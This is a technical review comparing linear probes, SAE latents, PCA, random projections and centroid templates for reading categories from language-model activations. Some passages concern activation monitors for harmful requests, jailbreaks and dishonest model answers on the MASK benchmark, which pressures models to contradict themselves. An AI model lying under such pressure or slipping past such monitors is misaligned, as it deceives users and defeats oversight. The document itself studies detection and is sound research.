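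The changing set of active latents can also be a problem for readouts based on distance. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tried to predict when an image classifier would be wrong. They described each image's feature vector with a limited set of directions, then measured how far the remainder lay from the remainders of training images in the predicted class. PCA and two kinds of ordinary autoencoder gave AUCs within 0.002 of each other, while an SAE's was about 0.02 lower. Shin and Kim suggest that because an SAE uses different directions for each image, the remainders of similar images no longer lie close together. This is only indirect evidence about reading categories, since the task was to predict a classifier's mistakes from what a set of directions leaves out. The method also relies on distances between examples, which a linear probe doesn't use.

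### Freezing parts of the dictionary at random

A good score from a latent suggests that the SAE has learned the category. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference with SAEs that kept some parts random during training. A random projection keeps a random set of linear features of the activation, but these SAEs also set most features to zero, using a threshold or similar rule.

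They tested three designs:

- In a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns freely.
- In a frozen encoder, the weights that determine each latent's response are random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, each dictionary direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder again learns freely.

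The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries of 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. For the probing tests, the researchers ranked the latents by difference in averages, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, and trained a linear probe on the top one or five. The categories included professions, sentiment, languages, programming languages and news topics. The results below are for the BatchTopK design, which keeps the largest latents across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token:

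| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy, 1 latent | Accuracy, 5 latents | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The causal editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

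In the much-quoted comparison, the frozen decoder has an accuracy of 0.69 and the fully trained SAE 0.72. Chance is 0.5, so the frozen decoder keeps 87% of the SAE's above-chance accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained SAEs on explained variance, interpretability, probing and causal editing, but no single baseline does so on all four. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is much worse on explained variance and editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on explained variance and editing but is worse on probing.

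The gap in probing accuracy also depends on the layer and the design. With JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12, the frozen decoder had an accuracy of 0.702 and the trained SAE 0.704. At layer 19, a trained BatchTopK SAE reached 0.806 and the best frozen version 0.758. Across all the models, layers and designs in the appendix, training gave probes using one latent a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons, although each comparison had only three training runs per version. So it is too strong to say that frozen SAEs "match" trained ones in probing, but training helps much less than most readers of an SAE paper would expect.

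Interpretability scores were no better at separating the trained dictionaries from the partly random ones. The researchers had one language model describe each of 200 latents and another predict from the description which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7. A description that fits a latent well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept through training.

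### Which control tests the readout?

A probe reads latents that the encoder computes. Even with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder has learned when each latent should be active, so the latents are not random features. They show that a probe doesn't need learned dictionary directions, but not that it can do without a trained SAE.

The frozen encoder is the better control for a readout, because each latent responds to a random weighted sum of the coordinates and only its threshold is trained. Its accuracy was 0.638, and its margin above chance was 62% of the trained SAE's. By this measure, learning the encoder makes a real difference, but random features already provide more than half of a single latent's apparent success.

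Even the frozen decoder depends on the data. For the result in the table, its directions were drawn at random from a distribution with the same covariance as 100,000 real activations, so they tend to lie along directions of high variance. With directions spread evenly over the whole space, its accuracy was 0.669.

The soft-frozen decoder is the least random of the three. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. At that limit, the new direction is 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is any direction perpendicular to it. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost always nearly perpendicular to a given feature, so training could give any latent a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. The closest of 73,728 completely random directions would typically have a cosine of only 0.09 with that feature.

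Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed range of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a perfect match between a latent and the feature, but not a cosine of 0.6. Being able to adjust the directions within that range seems to have helped the SAE considerably, since the explained variance was 0.785 with the soft-frozen decoder and 0.430 with a fully frozen one that started from the same kind of random directions.

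The extra freedom mattered much less for probing. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced explained variance to 0.691, but reduced accuracy with one latent only from 0.659 to 0.637. This fits the idea that the probe depends mainly on the encoder.

### Why the best of 73,728 latents looks good

Each direction in a random dictionary carries a little of the category signal, as in a random projection. With enough directions, one will carry noticeably more than the rest, and choosing the best latent selects that direction.

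The size of this effect follows from the accuracy formula of the two-class example. Suppose the full probe has an accuracy of 0.95 and the scatter within the classes is equal in every direction. A random direction whose cosine with the best one is c then has an accuracy of Φ(1.645c). The table gives the accuracy of a typical random direction and of the best among 73,728, ignoring the activation threshold:

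| Dimensions of the space | Typical direction | Best of 73,728 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Real activations probably behave more like the second row, because most of their variance is in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. That would help explain how a frozen encoder can reach 0.638.

A latent picked on training data will keep this advantage on the test set, because its direction does contain some of the signal. But a score of 0.7 for the best of tens of thousands of latents is much weaker evidence that the SAE learned the category than the same score for a latent chosen in advance.

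Picking the best latent also inflates its measured accuracy, because some latents score well by chance. If 73,728 latents each classified 100 balanced examples independently and at random, the best would get about 71 right. Testing the chosen latent on held-out examples removes this inflation.

The massive-activations study indicates how much selection matters in a trained dictionary. Probes on 20 latents drawn at random from the active ones had average accuracies of 46–48% on its four tasks, depending on the model. Probes on the 20 most informative latents averaged 74–81%. Researchers usually compare selected latents with a full probe, but comparing them with equally well-selected latents from a frozen encoder would show how much the SAE's training contributed.

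### Recovering features that are known to exist

With real activations, nobody can check whether a latent matches one of the model's own features, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, and each feature had its own random direction. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

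When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%. Those three were JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A category that depends on a rare feature could therefore easily have no latent of its own, even in an SAE with a fairly good reconstruction score.

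When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found a close match (cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers think TopK's strict limit on each example allows fewer alternative solutions. But TopK showed no comparable advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions again did nearly as well as the trained one.

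The artificial task may be too hard in one respect, because it packs active features more densely than the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B did. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while those SAEs had an L0 of 160 in 2,304 dimensions. But Korznikov and colleagues argue that real data should be harder because its features are correlated. On SynthSAEBench, which includes such correlations, TopK again recovered features best. The percentages probably don't apply to language models, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without learning the right features.

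### A dictionary from the unembedding matrix

Like random directions, the model's unembedding matrix offers an alternative to a trained dictionary. It contains one learned row of weights per token, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, built a dictionary from this matrix alone, without running the model on any text.

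One method keeps only the sign of each weight and groups tokens whose rows have similar patterns of plus and minus. Each group becomes a feature, defined by the coordinates on which its tokens mostly agree. The feature's value for an activation is the share of those coordinates that have the expected sign. This makes the features nonlinear and ties them to individual coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status in the idealised account by Elhage and colleagues but appear to have one in practice.

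Nalagatla and colleagues compared 16,000 of these features with a Gemma Scope SAE of about the same size, at layer 25 of Gemma-3-4B. They averaged each feature over a document, selected the k features that best separated the classes in the training data, and fitted a logistic probe. The four datasets covered news topics, encyclopedia categories, languages and occupations:

| Features kept | Trained SAE | Unembedding dictionary |
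|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

A probe on SAE latents is clearly more accurate than one on unembedding features when each uses a single feature, but not when each uses 50. An SAE latent can represent something as broad as a sports article, whereas an unembedding feature represents a group of tokens, and a probe needs many such groups to recognise a topic. Training the SAE therefore reduced the number of features the probe needed.

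The model learned the unembedding matrix during training, so the unembedding dictionary is not a random control. It is closer to a vocabulary baseline, because averaging matches with groups of related tokens over a document is a lot like counting words by subject. Word counts alone would probably classify these four datasets well. The study includes neither a word-count classifier nor a full probe in this comparison, so it is hard to tell how much either dictionary adds beyond the text itself.

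The result also depends on the layer. With 50 features, the same unembedding dictionary matched separately trained SAEs at layers 19 and 32 but trailed them by 0.032 at layer 5.

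## When few examples or shifted data change the ranking

Most of the accuracies calculated so far for the two-class example use the true class averages and covariance. A real probe must estimate these from labelled messages, and each estimate adds error. A readout with less to estimate can score higher on a small sample even if it discards some of the category information, and the ranking can reverse as the sample grows.

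### Dimensions per example

Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, calculated how much accuracy linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the whitened form of the centroid template, loses to estimation. Take n training messages, half from each class, with d coordinates each. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, and with n and d both large and n greater than d,

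accuracy ≈ Φ( ½ · Δ²/√(Δ² + 4d/n) · √(1 − d/n) )

Here Δ² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which is 9.16 in the two-class example. The term 4d/n is the cost of estimating the two averages, and the factor √(1 − d/n) is the cost of estimating the covariance. Both depend on the number of dimensions per example, d/n. With d = 100, the accuracies are:

| Training messages | 110 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
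| LDA, averages and covariance estimated | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| LDA, covariance known | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Axis 2 alone, chosen in advance | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Plain centroids | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

With 200 messages, a classifier that uses only axis 2 is more accurate than LDA using all 100 axes, by 0.10. The single-axis classifier only has to learn a threshold and which side of it is spam, so ten messages are enough for an accuracy of 0.92. LDA needs about 8,200 messages to catch up, or about 2,400 if the covariance is given, and its eventual advantage is only 0.002.

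Bias is the error that remains even with unlimited training data, and variance is the error that comes from the particular training sample. The plain template has a large bias here because it ignores the spread within the classes, but its accuracy hardly depends on the size of the training set. With 110 training messages, it is about as accurate as LDA. With fewer than about 100, LDA can't be computed because the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse.

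Most full probes avoid this breakdown by using a penalty. Wang and Jiang also study a regularised LDA, which adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of the estimated covariance before inverting it. At λ = 0 this is ordinary LDA, and as λ grows its direction approaches the plain difference of means. The penalty in logistic regression similarly reduces variance but adds bias, so a full probe on 3,584 coordinates can work with 1,000 messages, which are too few for ordinary LDA.

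Estimating only the class averages can fail too. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, showed that small errors in thousands of coordinates of a class average can add up until the classifier is no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. If the classes are as far apart as in the two-class example (Δ² = 9.16) but the scatter is equal in all 3,584 dimensions, centroids estimated from 1,000 messages have an accuracy of 0.83, and centroids estimated from 20 messages have an accuracy of 0.57. Real activations are usually easier to classify than this, because most of their scatter lies in far fewer directions.

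Fan and Fan therefore recommend selecting features, and point out that even a feature that truly differs between the classes can lower accuracy if the difference is small. Axis 1 is such a feature. If the classifier is given the spread on both axes and already uses axis 2, adding axis 1 lowers accuracy when there are fewer than about 25 messages.

But selecting a feature also requires labelled data. The axis 2 classifier did so well because its axis was fixed beforehand. With an SAE, a researcher has to pick from thousands of latents using only a few labelled messages. Fan and Fan rank features by the t-statistic, which is the difference in averages divided by its standard error. This would put axis 2 ahead of axis 1, unlike the raw difference usually used to rank SAE latents.

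### A handful of positive examples

In monitoring, often only one class is short of examples. A developer may have thousands of harmless messages and three harmful ones. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the extra negative examples help. They trained probes with 1 to 150 positive examples to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9B's activations, and to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to contradict what it otherwise answers correctly.

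They compared four kinds of readout:

- a full linear probe with an L2 penalty
- a probe on the 1,024 SAE latents with the largest difference in averages
- a cosine template
- an attention-pooled probe

The first three each came in four versions with different pooling rules, making 13 probes in all. Each probe was trained once with equal numbers of positives and negatives and once with many negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty). The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall here is the share of positives a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

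| Test data | AUC, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | 0.000 | +0.093 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | +0.055 | +0.007 | +0.034 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.011 | −0.031 | −0.059 |

The AUC gain from extra negatives almost entirely disappeared by 50 positives, and on text messages the extra negatives mostly hurt performance. Using all available negatives is therefore supported when positives are few and the test data resemble the training data.

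Adding only negatives gives a limited gain because the error in the positive average remains. The error variance of the difference of means is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this sum is 0.4. Adding 1,745 negatives reduces it to about 0.2, as would adding five more of each. The negatives also show how activations spread within a class, which a trained probe can use but a cosine template can't.

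Very unequal classes can also make a threshold work badly without harming the ranking of messages. Wang and Jiang found that when classes are very unequal, the usual LDA threshold, halfway between the estimated averages, misclassifies the rarer class more often. In the two-class example with 5 spam and 1,750 ordinary messages, LDA has an AUC of about 0.88 but misses more than 80% of spam at that threshold. The average of five spam messages reflects many chance peculiarities that new spam doesn't share, so new spam falls short of the halfway point. Wang and Jiang correct for this by moving the threshold.

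Results also differ between individual readouts in Tyagi and Heimersheim's appendix. Attention probes had a lower AUC with many negatives, but often had high recall with balanced training. The readouts differed even more when the researchers added spam that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real ones. With 10 or 20 times as many positives, SAE probes kept improving, full probes levelled off and cosine templates got much worse.

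Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that repetitive synthetic messages shift the template's average. At 20 times the original number, 95% of the positive examples are synthetic, so the average mostly reflects the spam GPT-4o-mini generates. Unlike a trained probe, a template can't give less weight to features that don't help separate the classes.

The main comparison used fixed settings, reasonably, because three positive examples are too few to set any aside for validation. This tests the readouts as someone might use them in practice, but a fixed penalty may suit one set of features better than another. Spam is also an easy category for these models. Kantamneni and colleagues tuned every method on the much broader set of 113 tasks and found no consistent advantage for SAE probes when data was scarce.

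### Asking the model first

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found another way to get better results from few labeled examples. They appended a question to each text, such as whether it contains violence, and read the activations of a version of GPT-4o at the last token. The question lets the model gather the relevant information at that token, which makes the category easier to read but requires extra computation for every text.

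The experiment compared three readouts as the number of positive training examples grew: the last-token activation with the question, the last-token activation without it, and the maximum value of each of 1,000 SAE latents over the text, also without the question. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

The question helped most when examples were few, and raw activations with the question were the most data-efficient readout overall. SAE latents without the question did about as well when examples were plentiful. They also generally beat raw activations when neither used the question, which differs from the result of Kantamneni and colleagues. Combining the question with SAE latents added little.

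This advantage for SAEs may again come largely from using more tokens. The latents covered the whole text, while the main raw probe used one token. Max pooling made raw probes worse, and the study had no attention-pooled probe. Tillman and Mossing also pooled the latents' values before applying the SAE's threshold, and got about the same performance. Those values are weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, so taking the maximum along useful directions was enough without the sparse code.

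The sentiment task supports this explanation. On that task, max-pooled latents did worse than raw activations when there were few examples, and using only the last token's latents improved the results. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token already holds most of the sentiment signal, so the other tokens mainly add noise.

For both harassment and violence, they also trained probes on English texts and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations. In two of these four tests, SAE probes did worse on the new texts than raw last-token probes that had the same score on familiar texts. In all four, raw probes with the question did at least as well as those without it. The benefit of adding the question was therefore more likely to carry over to new texts than the benefit of using the SAE.

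### More data doesn't fix a misleading cue

Testing a probe on a different kind of text raises a different problem from training it on few examples. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three things a probe can learn. Noise is a pattern that holds only in the training examples, and more data removes it. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original dataset, including its test set, but fails on other data. True signal holds in the original dataset and on other data.

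Smith and colleagues expected sparse SAE probes to favour true signal, because a few meaningful latents would leave less room for minor cues. They tested this by training probes on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. The test prompts came from different collections and included new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a harmful text.

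The full probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. No single SAE latent could fit the training data, but probes on about 20 latents could. These probes were nearly perfect on familiar test prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap to the full probe.

To see whether the SAE had discarded useful information, the researchers also trained full-width linear probes on its reconstruction of each activation. These are the losses in AUC compared with a probe on the original activation:

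| SAE | Familiar test prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction seems almost lossless for this task on familiar prompts, but on new prompts the loss is more than 25 times as large for the original SAE. The directions it left out must have been nearly redundant in the original dataset, where other cues could replace them, and more important once those cues changed, so testing on familiar data alone would not have revealed the problem.

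The comparison isn't entirely even, because the SAE also helped improve the full probe. While inspecting latents, the researchers noticed one that activated on question marks, and found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting cues before training the final probes. Without the SAE, they might have trained a full probe that relied on punctuation.

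### One category, four new datasets

The ranking was clear for harmful intent, but results on one shifted dataset may not predict results on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) examined how well probes and latents detect whether a question can be answered from the information provided. The training data were 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, and the model was an instruction-tuned Gemma 2. On new SQuAD questions, the best single latents at layer 31 were about 80% accurate and the full probe was about 90% accurate.

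They then applied the same readouts to four other datasets:

| Dataset | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|
| Equations with known or unknown variables | The full probe and several latents did well |
| IDK, with questions in the style of SQuAD | A few latents matched the full probe |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | The latents did badly |
| Questions about a celebrity or an unknown person | The full probe did badly, but a few latents did fairly well |

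The full probe's lead on SQuAD therefore poorly predicted its lead on other datasets. Training on BoolQ instead changed the results again and often made them worse. Combining latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the new datasets the combinations were no more accurate than the best single latent.

At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked well on BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions, but training on SQuAD hadn't selected them. They see this as a failure of the search rather than of the SAE. They may be right, but they needed labels from the new datasets to find those latents, so they haven't shown how to find them in advance. The best of 131,000 latents will also often look good on the dataset used to choose it.

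### Familiar concepts in new combinations

A probe can also fail when the test data combines familiar concepts in new ways. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* studies this with artificial activations that hold more concepts than they have dimensions. In a small example, three concepts lie in a plane along the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. Their strengths are z₁, z₂ and z₃. Each text contains two of the concepts, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and the label is whether z₁ exceeds 0.5.

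Suppose each training text combines either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3. The linear score x₁ + x₂/√3 equals z₁ on the first kind of text and −z₃ on the second, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every training text correctly. On new texts that combine concepts 1 and 3, the score equals z₁ − z₃, so concept 3 cancels part of concept 1. If the strengths z₁ and z₃ are independent and uniform, the probe misses three quarters of the positives and its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%.

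More samples of the same training combinations would not help, because the probe already fits them perfectly. A method that is given the three directions, and the constraint that only two are active, can still recover z₁ exactly, because every point in the plane lies between just two of those directions.

The study's simulations used between 50 and 10,000 concepts. On withheld combinations, using the true dictionary to solve for each activation's sparse code separately gave an accuracy of about 0.97, whatever the number of concepts. With up to 500 concepts, the same approach with a learned dictionary reached 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it did worse than the probe because the learned dictionary no longer had the right directions. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any number of concepts. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the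 slower solver hardly helped, so the main fault was in the SAE's dictionary.

With 100 concepts, the learned dictionary became nearly perfect by 1,000 training examples, while SAE codes trailed linear probes at every training set size. A comparison with very few examples would have understated the learned dictionary's performance and given little idea of how far apart the methods would end up.

No one knows how often this failure affects real language models. The paper estimates that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and 20,000 with a linear one, while a typical model has 4,096. These estimates are rough because they leave out unknown constants. On ordinary test sets for Gemma-2-2B, the three methods had similar average accuracies, at 95.8% for the slower sparse coding, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for the SAE. No public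 benchmark withholds chosen combinations of concepts in natural text, so the ranking from simulations is still untested on such text.

### Personal data in Rakuten's messages

SAE probes did better in a comparison run by Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the company's work with Rakuten, a Japanese technology group that wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers trained the probes only on synthetic messages, in English and Japanese, then tested them on real ones. Each probe classified individual tokens using activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

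SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations, including attention probes, and lost less performance when moved from synthetic messages to real ones. They also generally did better when some training labels were wrong. But in a separate test on synthetic data, they had no advantage in English alone. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when partial matches counted.

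Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, but the test on real messages is the one Rakuten needed. The test is less informative about the features, because the final classifiers were not linear. The SAE probe used a random forest and the main raw probe used boosted decision trees. Both methods usually split the data on one feature at a time, which suits latents better than raw activations, where a category may be spread over thousands of coordinates. The researchers also tried logistic regression and chose the best-performing classifier for each set of features, so this advantage can't explain the whole gap.

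Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from those of earlier studies, including a larger shift in the data, the Japanese text, the need to classify single tokens and a smaller SAE dictionary, which may split concepts less. All of these differed at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered.

Smith and colleagues and Goodfire both tested readouts after a shift from one kind of text to another and got opposite rankings, so a readout's robustness can vary from one shift to another. Someone choosing a monitor should compare readouts at the number of labels they will have, and test them on messages from the setting where the monitor will run. Even 100 such messages, kept for testing only, can reveal a large drop in accuracy, but they are too few to detect a difference of one or two points between readouts. If no such messages exist, separate scores on several shifted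 datasets are more useful than their average, which would have hidden the opposite results on BoolQ and the celebrity questions.

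## What a gap between readouts shows about location

When a full probe beats a PCA-reduced probe or a set of SAE latents, and the gap remains with more training data and on new texts, researchers often take it as evidence about where the model represents the category. "Where" can mean four different things, and most gaps are evidence about only one of them.

### Four meanings of "where"

Location can mean a layer and a token. A researcher can find this kind of location by running any one of the five readouts at many positions. A gap between two readouts at one position doesn't help to find it. The result is often a broad region. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes on Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, distinguished navigation problems from logic problems throughout layers 0 to 15. Interventions pointed to layer 5 alone.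 Probe accuracy also peaked there, but the neighbouring layers were too similar for the probes alone to identify it.

Location can mean a set of directions, but the probe's direction (the filter) and the difference of means (the pattern) can differ. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* models an activation as the sum of the intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise. In such a model, a change in the noise can turn the probe's direction even if the concept's own effect stays the same. A paper that reports "the spam direction" therefore needs to state whether it means the filter or the pattern.

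For some concepts, a point in activation space matters more than a direction. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied concepts with many members, such as animals and countries. They moved a model's activation towards points sampled from a candidate region and checked whether the model then wrote about the concept. Regions centred on the average activation of the examples worked better than regions centred on zero, and much of that advantage came from the centre rather than the choice of directions.

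Location can mean a category's position in the variance ordering, which only a PCA sweep over k measures. A category confined to a single direction can fall anywhere in that ordering, so a late position is no evidence that the category is spread across many directions.

Finally, it can mean a number of dictionary latents, which a sparse probe measures as its k increases. These latents depend on the dictionary as well as the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports training SAEs several times on the same activations from different random starting points. In five models, only 47–63% of latents had a close match in another run. Of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage to GPT-2, about 47 had no close match. A claim such as "latent 640 represents spam" therefore applies to only one training run until someone finds a matching latent in another.

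Random projection doesn't measure any of these locations. It tests whether the choice of directions matters at all.

### What each gap can mean

| Pattern | Usual inference | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probe above PCA-reduced probe | The category lies in low-variance directions | The cut-off k fell just short of the useful component, or the scaling of coordinates moved it down | Sweep k to the maximum, with and without standardising |
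| Full probe above centroids | The class averages miss the category | The averages differ, but along a direction with a lot of noise | Whiten, with enough data to estimate the covariance |
| Full probe above random projection | The category occupies a few special directions | Scatter spreads over so many directions that any k random ones lose signal | Match dimensions with PCA, over many random draws |
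| Full probe above SAE latents | The SAE has not learned the category | The category needs more latents than the probe may use, or lies in the reconstruction error | Sweep the number of latents, then probe the reconstruction error |
| A reduced readout above the full probe | The reduction isolates the category | The full probe overfits | Add data and retune the penalty |
| All five agree | The model represents the category strongly | The words of the text give it away, or every score is near the ceiling | Try word counts, an untrained network and a harder test |

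With 1,000 training messages, at most 999 principal components have any variance. A full probe with an L2 penalty puts no weight outside the directions they span, because weight there would raise the penalty without lowering the training loss. A probe on all 999 components with the same penalty is therefore the same classifier as the full probe, so the gap between them must close by the end of the PCA sweep. The value of k at which it closes shows how many leading components are needed to match the full probe. A gap that remains at the end suggests a difference in scaling or tuning.

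For centroids, which classes the gap affects is more informative than its size. Avidan and colleagues correlated the per-class accuracies of templates and trained classifiers. The correlation was 0.87 in vision models, so mostly the same classes were difficult for both methods, but only 0.58 in the masked-word models, where the gap was widest. In the masked-word models, the trained classifier must be using some structure that helps certain classes much more than others. Whitening would test whether the spread within classes accounts for this.

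Matching dimensions takes some care when features are sparse. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts facts about clinical trials, compared SAE latents with a dictionary of random directions. On one task, a penalised probe kept 107 latents but 408 random directions, so the paper also reports the result for the 107 random directions with the largest weights. The match is still imperfect because about half of the random directions are active on any token, a far larger share than in a typical SAE.

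The gap between a probe on the full activation and a probe on a few latents often closes as more latents are added. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used GPT-2's activations to predict when the model would fail at a simple sentence-completion task. One latent gave an AUC of 0.839, ten gave 0.837, 50 gave 0.920 and 100 gave 0.927. All 24,576 latents gave 0.933, and the full activation gave 0.929. The scores for 100 latents, all latents and the full activation differ by less than their uncertainty. So the gap of 0.09 at one latent came from using too few latents, not from information the SAE had lost.

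If a gap remains with every latent available, the signal may be too diffuse for a sparse code. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when a signal spreads evenly over k perpendicular dictionary directions, a code that keeps only the K largest values captures at most about K·ln(k)/k of the signal's squared length. For K = 64 and k = 2,304, that is about a fifth. A strong signal on a single direction is still captured. Real dictionaries have more directions than the space has dimensions, so they may do better, but the bias towards concentrated signals is likely to remain.

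Agreement between all five readouts is the hardest pattern to interpret. If the scatter within classes is equal in all 3,584 dimensions and a random projection to 64 dimensions still allows an accuracy of 0.95, the two class averages must be about 25 standard deviations apart in the full space. More plausibly, the scatter is concentrated in far fewer directions. In either case, almost any 64 directions would give similar accuracy, so the question of which directions hold the category has no precise answer.

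Agreement between the readouts also doesn't show that the model computed the category. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models change during pretraining, therefore also fits probes to the untrained model's activations and to the prompt's tokens. If both of these controls also score 0.99, the five readouts agree because the task is easy.

### A neutrino model, where single latents explain little

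A physics model gives a clear example of information spread over many latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) examines PolarBERT, an eight-block transformer that estimates the direction a neutrino came from, using light pulses recorded by IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event as a vector of 256 numbers. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these vectors. On average, 16 latents were active per event, and the reconstruction explained 99.4% of the variance.

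They then used linear regression to read several measurements of an event's shape. These are continuous quantities and not classes, so the scores are R² values. The first three columns of results are for layer 8, the last layer:

| Measurement | Full activation | All latents | Best single latent | Latents for 90% of the all-latent score, layer 8 | Same, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time extent | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 | 16 |
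| Linearity | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 | 128 |
| Vertical extent | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 | 64 |
| Charge concentration | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 | 64 |

For the first three measurements, the SAE kept everything a linear readout could use, but no single latent came close to the full score, so the low single-latent scores reflect information spread across latents. For charge concentration, however, even a probe on all 1,024 latents fell 0.09 short. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, given about 70,000 training events. The missing information is probably in the reconstruction error, which accounts for only 0.6% of the variance, but the study didn't probe that error.

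The counts are upper bounds, since the procedure chose latents greedily and a smaller set might suffice. Only about 16 latents are active per event, so a measurement that needs 256 relies on different latents for different events. The study's clearest latent, for bright events with little noise, was active on only 14% of events. A latent that is usually zero can't track a quantity that varies on every event, so part of the spread across latents comes from predicting a number instead of a class. When the target was a class label, the same latent separated clean events from noisy ones with an AUC of 0.911.

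The tenth principal component alone held information about clean, noisy and bright events, with AUCs of 0.846, 0.847 and 0.848. The SAE had a separate latent for each category. The latents for clean and noisy events had AUCs of 0.911 and 0.840. The latent for bright events was close to chance on individual events, at 0.532, although its average activation rose with brightness.

The result also depends on the layer. A single latent at layer 2 identified an event's depth in the detector with an AUC of 0.986, while the best latent at layer 8 had an AUC of 0.598. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues rightly don't conclude that the network has lost the information, because the vectors for individual pulses can still carry it and later blocks can use them.

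### From "decodable here" to "used here"

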